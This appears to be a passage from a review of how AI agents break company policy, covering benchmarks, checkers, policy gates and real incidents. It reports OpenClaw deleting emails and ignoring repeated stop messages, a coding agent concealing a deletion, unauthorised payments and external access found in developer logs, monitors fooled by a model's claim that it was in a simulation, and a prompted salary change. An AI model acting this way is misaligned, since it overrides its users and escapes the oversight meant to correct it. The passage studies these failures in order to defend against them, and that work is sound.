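Checks on an agent's actions can miss errors that a check on the final records catches. In one CRM-Agent-Bench run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a payment of $15.50, sent a receipt, awarded 155 loyalty points and logged the transaction. The simulated customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools had not provided. The agent wrongly said it had made up its earlier results, and later repeated the whole checkout. It passed the checks on whether it had used all the required tools, used them in the right order and told the customer the right number of points. It failed only the check on the loyalty balance, which was 310 instead of 155. Only 200 of the 555 tasks include a check on the records, so a similar duplicate could go unnoticed in the others.

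### Rules that depend on facts the agent can't see

PhantomPolicy, a test by Wu and Gong, covers eight kinds of cases in which the agent can't see the fact that makes an action forbidden.

| Kind of violation | What the agent can't see |
|---|---|
| Context boundary | The conversation began in an internal channel, so its content must not go to outsiders |
| Text-output leakage | Figures that the user typed into the chat are confidential |
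| Oversharing | One file in a folder is restricted |
| Audience restriction | Only certain staff, such as HR, may read a document |
| Accumulated session leakage | A report that the agent read earlier is internal, and its summary for an outsider draws on it |
| Cross-context dataflow | A document is confidential from the very party it concerns, such as legal strategy about a supplier |
| High-value resource | An email thread that the user wants to delete belongs to a live legal case |
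| Temporal validity | The recipient has left or their contract has ended |

The test has 60 risky cases and 60 similar ones in which the action is permitted. Wu and Gong first labelled the runs according to how they had designed the cases. Reviewers then read all 600 runs, 120 from each of five models, and changed 32 labels. In 14 of those runs, the agent had avoided the violation in a risky case, for example by declining the request. In the other 18, it had broken a rule in a case designed to be harmless. These 32 runs, 5.3% of the total, were the only ones in which an agent behaved differently from what the designers expected.

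Wu and Gong also added general rules to the agents' instructions, still without revealing which files or contacts the rules covered. Violations in the risky cases fell from 286 of 300 to 122. The effect varied widely by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 breaking a rule in 15 of its 60 cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. The published counts for the permitted cases cover only violations, so readers cannot tell whether agents started refusing harmless requests. When a forbidden request and a permitted one look identical to the agent, some violations or needless refusals are unavoidable, as the proof about identical situations shows.

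### Simulating an action before allowing it

Wu and Gong's remedy, Sentinel, is a checker with access to data that the agent lacks. It stores this data as a graph of contacts, documents, projects and groups. Each item has labels, such as "internal" or "inactive", and links that show how it is related to other items.

Suppose an agent reads a brief written for partner companies, then an internal financial report, and then tries to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for another company. Sentinel allows both reads but keeps a record of them. Before the email goes out, it works through the following steps:

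1. It translates the email into changes to the graph. Here there are two new links, one showing information flowing from the brief to Tom and one showing it flowing from the report to Tom.
2. It applies these changes to a temporary version of the graph.
3. It tests that version against seven rules. The first link is acceptable because partners may see the brief. The second breaks the rule that internal information must not reach outsiders.
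4. It blocks the email and discards the temporary version.

For some less serious rules, or when the graph lacks the data for a decision, Sentinel asks the user instead of blocking the action.

Wu and Gong compared Sentinel with a checker that could see only the content of messages and files and looked for signs such as dollar amounts or the word "salary". Sentinel classified 93.0% of runs correctly, and the content checker 68.8%. Neither raised many false alarms, but Sentinel caught 88% of violations and the content checker caught 40%. Sentinel missed 37 violations, including ten where it asked the user for clarification, which the scoring counts as a miss.

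The comparison gives Sentinel an advantage. The content checker was deliberately simple, whereas commercial products also use data about the organisation. Wu and Gong also wrote the cases, the company data and Sentinel's rules, so a real company's policies would probably fit those rules less well.

Sentinel's performance also depends heavily on complete data. In a separate test, it caught every violation when the graph was complete. Wu and Gong then removed contacts and documents at random. With 90% of them left, Sentinel caught an average of 87% of violations, and with half left it caught 52%. Removing just the best-connected outside contact lowered the detection rate by 23 percentage points. Without the labels that show who and what is internal or external, it caught 40%.

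This test removed records but did not make any outdated. If the graph still listed a lawyer as active after the contract had ended, Sentinel would allow the email, just as an agent relying on the same outdated record would send it.

### Violations that no single step reveals

Sentinel could stop the email to Tom because it had recorded what the agent read earlier. Many checks cover only the current step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes workflows in which every step follows its own rules but the workflow as a whole breaks company policy. Its examples are hypothetical and mostly concern commercial insurance.

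In threshold laundering, a step checks a total before it has finished changing. For example, an insurer might require a manager to review any applicant with more than $250,000 of losses in the last five years. The first document lists $210,000, so the check sends the application for an automatic quote. A second document then adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the check has already run, and the insurer quotes a price without a manager's review. This is another check-to-use gap, but the change comes from a later step of the same workflow rather than from someone outside it.

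If there were only one total, the insurer could move the check to the end. Kurady and colleagues argue that this doesn't work when several totals become final at different points. They propose recalculating every total from the original documents before the insurer commits to anything.

Using the original documents matters because earlier steps may have changed what the final check counts. In another of their examples, the insurer must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions, meaning significant departures from its guidelines. The first agent finds four. Later steps correct an address, match one loss to a claim already on file and classify a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible, but the final check now counts only one exception and doesn't escalate the application.

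Context collapse happens when a series of accurate summaries removes the facts that a reviewer needs. Kurady and colleagues describe an application with five facts that together warrant careful review: an ambiguous business classification, an unverified sprinkler certificate, a large past loss still under investigation, a gap in previous insurance cover and a pending lawsuit.

The first summary omits the sprinkler certificate because outside data now supplies a fire-protection rating. The next omits the gap in cover and the lawsuit because neither affects the standard price calculation. It still gives the past loss as $180,000 but no longer mentions the investigation. Only one of the original five facts, the ambiguous classification, reaches the underwriter, who reads the file carefully and approves the application.

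Each summary was faithful to the one before it, so comparing consecutive summaries would not reveal the problem. A more sceptical underwriter would have missed it too, because the lost facts were not in the file. The loss resembles compaction, except that evidence disappears instead of a rule. Kurady and colleagues propose keeping the original application and working out the decision again from it. They acknowledge that this could cost nearly as much as handling the application without automation.

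### Experiments on handoffs

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested similar failures with teams of agents in simulated companies, using ten models for each kind of work. In one test, a finance manager says in a meeting that they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents in different roles then summarise the deal, update the customer record and the sales forecast, and email the customer.

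The first summary usually lost the manager's uncertainty. Of the 146 that the researchers could assess, 137 (93.8%) misstated how tentative the manager's support was, but only three were wrong about whether the company had made a decision. Errors about the decision usually appeared in the next step, where 43 of 150 customer records had the wrong decision status. A status field may have no good way to record that a manager is inclined to agree, which would push the next agent to enter something more definite.

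Of the 150 final emails, 38 (25.3%) were wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Incorrect information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps corrected it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. The 93.8% figure measures how often a qualification was lost, and far fewer runs ended with a customer receiving a false promise or a false account of progress.

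In another test, five service agents shared an overall company cap on compensation, and each could compensate the same customer up to a certain amount without asking the finance department. Together they exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although individual payments could stay within each agent's own limit. The agents had a tool for looking up earlier payments but used it less when they were under more pressure to perform.

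Delegation also caused violations. In 70 of 90 runs, a person received restricted information after an agent passed their request to a specialist agent with wider access. The specialist could have asked what the person was entitled to see, but did not in any run.

Ma and colleagues then repaired each workflow and ran it 20 more times with one model. The agents stayed within the compensation cap in every run, and no restricted information reached the wrong person. The handoff error still occurred in three runs. With only 20 runs, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 17%.

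### Errors in the tests themselves

The expected answers in these tests are sometimes wrong. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline tasks reports known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Some expected answers contradict the policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. An agent would have to break the policy to pass such a task. Princeton HAL also offers a version with only the other 26 tasks.

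Some benchmark errors cause agents that did everything right to be marked as failing. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks: A Validity Audit of Tool-Calling Evaluation* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two reservations and asks what their other flights will cost. The remaining flights cost $402 and $306, so the agent correctly answered $708, and it made all the right changes to the database. It failed because the expected answer was $1,628, which included the cancelled reservations.

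Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected airline, retail and telecom tasks, partly in response to an audit by Amazon. Scores from before and after the corrections are not directly comparable. Newer tests need similar work. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand before release and corrected 101.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. In a run that Banerjee and colleagues describe, the customer gave a PIN that was not in its script. The agent tried it 18 times without success and ran out of time, even though it had already found the delivery status the customer wanted. When the researchers replaced the model playing the customer, average scores for six agents changed by no more than two percentage points, but between 7% and 14% of individual results changed. Repeating a test with the same simulated customer changed 5% to 10% of individual results,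 so one failed run is weak evidence about how an agent handles a particular rule.

Even a test without errors may leave many rules untested. Koren and colleagues asked two language models which airline policy rules an agent would be tempted to break in each of the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. By one model's count, 31% of the rules were tested this way in enough tasks to count as covered; by the other's, 46% were. An agent could therefore score well while regularly breaking rules that the tasks rarely or never test.

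## Reports from deployed systems

Companies that use agents with real customers often learn that an action was wrong only if someone checks it later, whereas researchers running a simulated workplace know the right answer before the agent starts. Companies may also have reasons not to publish what they find. One of the few detailed accounts of an agent applying an outdated company policy comes from a consumer lender.

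### A verification step that the lender had dropped

A lender must verify applicants' identities before giving them credit, a duty known as Know Your Customer (KYC). Guda and colleagues deployed agents to do this for a US consumer credit product. The earlier process, which combined automatic rules with manual review, handled about 100 cases a day and took a median of two to three days per case. In the new process, a coordinating agent runs four others in a fixed order. They verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, work out which bank-transfer rules apply and decide whether the applicant needs an extra round of checks (step-up verification). About four in five cases now finish the same day without human involvement. The rest go to reviewers, who complete them within a week.

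Written policy determines when an applicant needs step-up verification. A compliance team maintains the documents, an automatic feed delivers each new version, and a person has to approve that version before the agents can use it. The compliance team removed the step-up requirement for applicants above a certain credit score. The feed delivered the revised document, but nobody had approved it, so the agents kept retrieving the old version and asking these applicants for verification that the revised policy no longer required.

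Internal audit found the error, which operational monitoring had missed. Every component worked as intended. The search returned the latest approved version of the document, and the agents applied it correctly. Extra verification also looks like ordinary diligence, and applicants asked for it can't tell that the rule requiring it no longer applies. Guda and colleagues propose an automatic check on completed cases, but it would have passed these cases too if the store still listed the old version as approved and in force.

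The applicants lost time, and the lender may have broken US rules against unfair treatment of consumers. If the revision had added a check instead of removing one, the same delay would have let applicants through without the new check.

The approval step is useful because it stops an agent from following a faulty document or a draft. But in this case the compliance team had already changed the policy, and the approval concerned only whether the agents could use the new text. While it was pending, the lender's agents were still following the old rule.

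Guda and colleagues suggest a remedy that keeps the approval step. The dates the compliance team sets for each policy would determine whether it is in force, no matter how recently someone approved it. The software would treat a new version awaiting approval as a warning that the current one may soon be replaced, and would send affected cases to human reviewers instead of letting the agents decide them under the old rule.

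The remedy could greatly increase reviewers' workload. Suppose the lender handles 100 cases a day and already sends 20 to reviewers. If half of the other 80 depend on the changed rule, reviewers would receive 60 cases a day, three times their normal load, until someone approved the new version. The warning also depends on the feed, so if the compliance team agrees a change on Monday but publishes the document on Friday, the software gets no alert in between. Guda and colleagues have released code with a test of the remedy, but the test uses synthetic data, and they report no results from using the remedy at the lender.

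The lender's operational and audit records are confidential, so outsiders cannot check the account of this case. The account also omits the length of the wait for approval and the number of applicants affected, which could be anywhere from a handful to thousands.

The paper is also inconsistent about what happened. One passage attributes the failure to the delay before approval, while another describes the approval step as a remedy the lender introduced afterwards. If the second account is right, something else must have kept the old version in use. In both accounts, the agents applied a superseded rule until an audit caught the error, but the cause is less certain, and the proposed remedy addresses one particular cause.

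The lender's access reviews also found that the agents' tools ran under service accounts (logins meant for software) with much wider permissions than an identity check needs. The reviewers objected to the access itself, not to any misuse of it. The lender's system for managing access was designed for human employees with defined jobs and could not limit a login to one agent's task.

### The OpenClaw inbox

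At the lender, a rule stayed in use after the company had dropped it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described what seemed to be the opposite problem, in which her agent had lost an instruction that was still in force.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes the screenshot she published. She had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. It began removing emails in bulk. The screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to bin everything from before 15 February that was not on its keep list. She ran to the computer and shut down the processes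 there.

She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed her instruction. This explanation is plausible because agents in Wang and colleagues' email experiment deleted messages without approval only after compaction. The agent's list of emails to keep is also consistent with a summary that preserved the state of the task but dropped the condition attached to it.

The lost instruction is still only Yue's diagnosis, and she was less sure of it than much of the coverage suggests. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents it as fact. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue said she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. "Maybe I missed something," she wrote, adding that she had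 not worked that part out. An instruction she overlooked could have encouraged the agent to act, or the agent could have ignored a rule that was still in its context, as agents occasionally did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. OpenClaw's summary would show whether the rule survived, but none of these accounts includes it.

When Yue asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, but it is weak evidence that the instruction was in the agent's context during the deletions. Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have produced this answer from the question alone.

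She sent the messages telling the agent to stop after the deletions had begun, so compaction of the earlier conversation does not explain why the agent ignored them. The harness may have held the messages back until the model finished its run of commands, in which case a better model would have made no difference, or the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot is consistent with both explanations.

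Accounts of the damage differ too. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while Windows Central and The Daily Star report that it deleted hundreds of emails. The agent also wrote "hundreds" in its apology, which is a poor source for a count. It said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" the emails, and most email services let users recover emails from the trash or archive.

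Yue was trying out an experimental tool on her own email, not in a company workflow, and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, has called it unfinished. She trusted the agent because it had handled a small test inbox well for weeks. If her diagnosis is right, that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem. A company might easily end up in the same position if it pilots an agent on short cases and then gives it long ones.

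### Breaches with no sign of stale context

Agents have also done serious damage without any sign that their information was out of date. Windows Central mentions a 12-day programming experiment in 2025 in which a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a company's work and then concealed the deletion. The Daily Star cites a Bloomberg report about Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his messages to automate some tasks. The agent sent his contacts more than 500 messages he had not asked for.

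Neither account mentions a fact, rule or permission that had changed beforehand. On this evidence, the agents went beyond what their users wanted, and rereading their sources would not have stopped them. A limit on deletions, or on messages per hour, might have done so.

These cases often appear in the same lists as Yue's inbox because the visible harm is similar, but the cause matters more when choosing a remedy. If compaction removed her instruction, protecting that instruction would probably have prevented most of the damage. The same protection would not have helped Boyd unless his agent had also lost an instruction he gave it.

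### Written rules and notes that go out of date

OpenClaw ended its apology by saying it had saved a new rule to its memory that required it to show its plan and get approval before acting. Programmers similarly add a rule by hand after a coding agent makes a mistake, writing it in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session.

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites two studies of how developers' rules for AI change over time. Cai and colleagues surveyed 99 practitioners, and 78% of the developers said they had changed rules to correct AI errors, most often by adding prohibitions. Chakrabarti examined 1,867 code repositories and found that rule files grew by an average of 226% over their lifetimes and that older instructions were less likely to be deleted than newer ones. The survey relies on developers' memories of how they responded to errors, and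 it doesn't measure how often agents make them.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's own study follows one set of rules for six weeks in September and October 2026. He keeps his job applications, language study and deadlines in a repository of text files, which three AI tools edit every day. He recorded each agent mistake that might happen again, along with any fix, for a total of 118 failures.

Outdated documentation was the largest class, with 48 failures, but 35 of these came from two full audits of the repository on a single day. Without that day, the class accounts for 13 of 83 failures, fewer than wrong facts stated by an agent (20) or technical failures of the tools (14). How common the problem looks therefore depends on how thoroughly someone searched for it.

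Each of these 48 failures is a statement in a file that was no longer true, such as a script count that nobody updated after adding a script. An agent that later reads the file may act on the outdated statement, but the study does not measure how often that happened.

After each fix for one kind of outdated statement, a new kind appeared within one to nine days. In September, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for files that have to change together. Wrong counts of skills (files of instructions for particular tasks) and scripts turned up next, and he added a check for those. References to scripts that he had renamed or retired followed. In the whole record, 13 of the 48 failures recurred in some form. For the other 35, it was too early to tell or the evidence was missing.

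To stop agents on his laptop from editing old copies of files, one user set up a timer that fetched the latest changes in the background, but it also ran while agents were working. On 197 occasions it set their unsaved edits aside, fetched the changes and put the edits back. Some of these updates caused conflicts in the middle of a session. He then made the timer wait until no agent was active.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether a model could find outdated rules by reading through a company's documents. He used a copy of the repository containing 47 statements he knew were out of date, and had three models each run the audit three times.

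| Model | Known stale statements found per run, on average | Planted errors found per run, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |

Repeating the audit helped only a little. The three Sonnet runs together found 30 of the 47 statements, and all nine runs missed the same 12. Opus may have done worse than Sonnet because it handed the reading to copies of Haiku, though the study did not test this.

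The audits did best where two current files disagreed. Across all nine runs, they found 30 of the 37 statements that contradicted another file, but only 2 of the 5 that a reader would need the repository's history to identify. The models had access to that history, so they failed to consult or interpret it. An outdated rule would resemble the second group if it were the company's only copy.

The 20 errors planted for the test were easier to find than the real ones, so a trial with planted errors alone would have made the audit look better than it was. Models caught a wrong schedule in all 27 attempts but an outdated deadline in only 3 of 9. Even the result for real errors probably overstates the models' performance, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47 statements. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so such an audit is a good source of corrections,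 but the documents may still be outdated when it finds no errors.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, three times each, on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the automatic check, the agent left outdated counts elsewhere in all three runs when it added a new skill. With the check, the software rejected the change and listed the outdated lines, and the agent corrected them in both runs where it attempted the task.

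In another old failure, an agent quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed. In the replay, the agent read the newest entry first in all six runs, including the three without the rule telling it to. Newer models may no longer need that rule, although three runs are too few to be confident. He suggests recording which model made each rule necessary and testing the rule again after an upgrade. The 30 replays took about ten minutes and cost roughly $3.55.

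The replays also showed by accident how an old record can mislead an agent. Each ran on an old copy of the repository, but the agent took the date from the computer's clock, which made past deadlines look imminent. In 7 of the 30 runs, the agent declined the task, following a sound rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was close.

All of this comes from one man's files. He wrote the rules, made most of the fixes, chose which failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify them. A company with several departments and a compliance team could have more or fewer outdated documents.

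### How long wrong actions stay hidden

Yue noticed the deletions within minutes because the agent's commands appeared in her chat. The lender's error lasted until an audit. AI developers have published dates for a few other cases after searching their own logs. Those incidents happened during model testing or training and involved actions without permission. The developers do not attribute them to outdated information, so the cases are useful here only to show how long such an action can go unnoticed.

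Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, describes four cases from June. OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent made a payment without permission on 26 June, and the company discovered it in September, at least nine weeks later. In another, a second model grading the agent's work did not consistently flag the misconduct. OpenAI had published 19 cases by then, most of them from May or June. Forlini writes that the company did not "discover or disclose" these until months later, so the time to detection is unclear for most of them.

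In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of earlier test runs. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigator, its staff found a batch that the search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

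Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a model reviewed the 9.2 million records that remained, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

That first pass worked because internet access leaves recognisable traces in a log. The text of a superseded rule looks the same in a log as that of a rule still in force, so the lender could not have found its unnecessary checks by searching for suspicious words.

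A model that reviews logs can also repeat the agent's mistake. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed one of the incidents because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Similarly, a reviewer who reads that an agent "applied the current policy" may accept the claim unless there is a separate record of that day's policy.

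These delays are not typical. The companies had kept detailed records and were searching them, which would tend to shorten the delay. But the searches began months after some of the incidents, and a company that reviewed its logs every week might have found those incidents much sooner. The delays reported in *When Errors Become Narratives* are not typical either, because they cover only failures that someone eventually found.

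### Why incident counts give no rate

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, one of the more careful collections, comes from METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. METR catalogued 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. It scored each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and whether it tried to conceal this. In 25 cases the agent knowingly went beyond its task and tried to conceal it.

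The lender's agents would probably not qualify for this list, because they did not intend to exceed their task and applied the only policy available to them. A list of agents that knowingly overreach will include few cases of stale context, no matter how common they are, because an agent that relies on an outdated fact usually has no sign that anything is wrong.

General incident databases depend heavily on news coverage, and several entries can describe the same event. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers the incident with Yue's inbox. It is based on a single news report and describes the agent only as having "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) covers the same incident in an AI-generated summary. Together, the entries, the press reports and the weblog make six accounts, but they should not be counted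 as separate confirmations because they all rely on Yue's own posts.

Even a list without duplicates has no denominator. Suppose agents take M actions, a share r of these are wrong, someone notices a wrong action with probability d, and a noticed case becomes public with probability p. The expected number of public cases is then

M × r × d × p.

The number of cases in a catalogue depends on both how many wrong actions occur and how often people notice and report them. The same 44 cases could come from a few hundred wrong actions, or from millions if people almost never notice and report them.

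The chance of discovery also varies with the kind of error, so the lists can't show which errors are most common. Suppose agents make 10,000 wrongful deletions and 10,000 unnecessary identity checks. If 1% of the deletions and 0.01% of the checks become public, a list will contain about 100 deletions and one identity check. A company that used this list to set its priorities would concentrate on deletions, even though unnecessary checks were just as frequent.

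Dividing four incidents by the 481 million records in Anthropic's wider search would give a meaningless rate, because many of the recorded runs had no internet access and so could not have produced an incident of that kind. Anthropic was also not searching for outdated facts or rules.

The lender is closer to having a usable error rate. It knows how many applications its agents have decided, and its auditors can establish which policy was in force on each day. They could draw completed cases at random and decide each one again under the policy that applied at the time. If they found no errors in 30 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. If they found none in 300, it would probably be below 1%.

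## Permission designs, from policy gates to approvals tied to current facts

A company that checks a sample of completed cases, as the lender could, finds wrong actions only after the agent has taken them. It can also try to prevent them by withholding a tool from the agent or by checking the agent's requests before they take effect.

### Least privilege

Least privilege is a long-standing security principle that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that answers questions about annual leave needs to read leave balances, but not to change them or access payroll.

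In a 2025 internal security test at ServiceNow, which sells workflow software, testers used prompts to make one of the company's HR agents change employees' salaries. The agent was meant only to handle routine HR requests, but it had access to a function that could write to the compensation database, and no control outside the model stopped it. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) describes the test based on an interview with Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer. The account is second-hand and omits how many attempts the testers needed.

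Without that function, the agent could not have changed a salary, no matter how persuasive the testers were. This protection doesn't depend on the model understanding or remembering a rule, so it still works after compaction. It needs upkeep because companies keep giving agents new tools. Casey recommends listing what each agent can read and change, and putting the strictest controls on agents that can alter financial or personnel records. He also recommends testing and approving changes to an agent's instructions and tools the same way as changes to other production software.

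Least privilege can't stop an agent from misusing a tool it needs for its job. An agent that enters pay rises must be able to write to the compensation database, so it could still enter a rise that the company has since cancelled. Permissions usually cover a tool or a set of records, but many rules concern a particular use of the tool, such as paying this claim at this amount today.

The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore argues for checking authority at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. A valid credential identifies the caller but does not show that the right person delegated this action for this task. An agent with wide access may be working for someone with much less, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Ma and colleagues' specialist agents had this problem when they gave people restricted information.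 The review also lists limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems, since a series of permitted calls can add up to a forbidden total.

### How a policy gate works

A policy gate checks each call before it takes effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built simple gates for the simulated airline in τ²-bench. When an agent asks to cancel a reservation, the process is as follows:

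1. The harness intercepts the request before it reaches the airline's booking system.
2. The gate reads the reservation's current record, including the fare type, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip.
3. It applies the airline's cancellation rule, written as a short piece of code, to those facts.
4. If the rule permits the cancellation, the call goes through unchanged. Otherwise the gate blocks it and returns a reason, and the agent can try something else.

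Written as a function, the gate is

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

It makes no changes of its own and never calls a language model, so the same request on the same data always gets the same answer.

The simulated airline needs such a gate because its cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists. The tool will cancel a non-refundable booking if the agent requests it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failed runs ended with incorrect data in the database and no tool error.

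Reddy and colleagues used four gates, which covered cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and attempts to change a record the agent had not read. Across 250 runs, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% with the gates. A repeat with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%.

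Blocking an agent's actions can help it finish more tasks. A forbidden cancellation usually ruins the task, because it leaves the database in the wrong state and nothing prompts the agent to repair it. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the record stays intact and the agent has another chance to complete the task. Most of the gains came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be chance.

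GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues ran that test only once, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

### Auditing the gate

Reddy and colleagues also compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted a block as wrong if the reference solution includes that call. This audit covered a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that they had left out of the main test. The last column gives the change in task success, in percentage points, when they removed one of the five gates.

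| Gate | Calls blocked | Wrong blocks | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 40 | +3 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 | +6 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. If a programmer misreads a rule, the code gives the same wrong answer every time. A company that counted every block as a prevented violation would have thought this gate was useful.

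The passenger gate was never wrong, yet the agent succeeded more often when the researchers removed it. The increase could be due to chance, but a correct block can also leave an agent stuck. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

The cancellation gate worked best in a task where the customer lies to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gate succeeded in all 16 attempts across several set-ups, while no set-up without it succeeded more than once in 16. The gate checks the booking record and ignores the customer's account of it, so false claims can't change its decision.

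Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a forbidden cancellation produces an error and changes nothing. Adding gates there lowered success from 40 to 37 of 64 runs, partly because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. A company that controls its own tools may do better to build the rules into them.

The gain also depends on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points rather than 12 on eight airline tasks picked for this type of failure. Reddy and colleagues wrote the gates and tested them on the same set of tasks. They did not test whether stating those four rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well.

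### Verifiers that read the conversation

The airline's policy also requires an agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before booking. Reddy and colleagues' gates can't check this because they don't receive the conversation as input. A booking call looks the same whether or not the customer agreed, so any check that sees only the call must sometimes be wrong, by the proof about identical situations.

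Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, found that 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. Their system, PolicyGuard, uses a second language model as a verifier. Whenever the agent tries to change something, the verifier receives the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool and the conversation so far. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it with a short message naming what is missing, such as an insurance offer the agent never made. Calls that only read data skip the verifier.

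The researchers compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into Python checks. In this test, ToolGuard's checks did not receive the conversation. The first three columns of figures show the share of 50 airline tasks that the agent got right in all four attempts.

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard | Changes blocked by ToolGuard | Changes blocked by PolicyGuard |
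|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 74% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 79% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 71% | 58% |

PolicyGuard produced gains of 12 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With it, all three agents correctly refused in all four attempts at each of the 24 tasks that called for a refusal. Without a guard, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each done so on only 18 of those tasks. That improvement accounted for their whole gain, as neither improved on the 26 tasks that required a change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had already managed 23 of the refusals, so most of its gain came from tasks that required a change, where it went from 13 to 15. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average success rate per attempt stayed at about 70%, but it became more consistent, succeeding every time at some tasks where it had previously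 succeeded only sometimes.

These results don't show that models generally make better gates than code. ToolGuard blocked many legitimate changes, but Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate made no wrong blocks in 161. The quality of the rules matters a great deal. So does the kind of rule, because code can look up a fare class in the database, but a customer's agreement may exist only in the chat.

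Using an independent verifier seems to matter too. When Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 review its own proposed changes with the same policy and checklist, it got 50% of tasks right in all four attempts, compared with 58% when a separate verifier running on the same model reviewed the changes.

Model-based verifiers also make errors. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PolicyGuard's verifier rejected a customer's clear agreement to the changes and the payment because the customer had not replied with the word "yes". The agent succeeded at that task in all four attempts without PolicyGuard but in only one with it. In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the verifier accepted the agent's claim that a gift card held $200, enough to cover a $192 fare difference. The card's actual balance was too low, and only the booking system's own check stopped the payment.

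The extra model calls cost between 0.7 and 1.6 US cents per task. The delay was more noticeable, averaging 13 seconds per task with GPT 5.4, 19 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller verifier shortened the typical check on a GPT 5.4 agent from 7.9 seconds to 2.6, but it also reduced the gain in success from 12 points to 6.

That delay lengthens the gap between checking a fact and acting on it. A company can have a model judge whether the customer agreed, then have code check the balance just before the money moves.

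### Keeping an agent on the right procedure

Some policies mainly specify an order of steps. A telecom agent helping with a broken connection has to identify the customer, diagnose the fault, suggest a repair and check that it worked. The agent may complete several of those steps without changing any company record, so a gate that runs only when a record changes will miss a skipped diagnosis.

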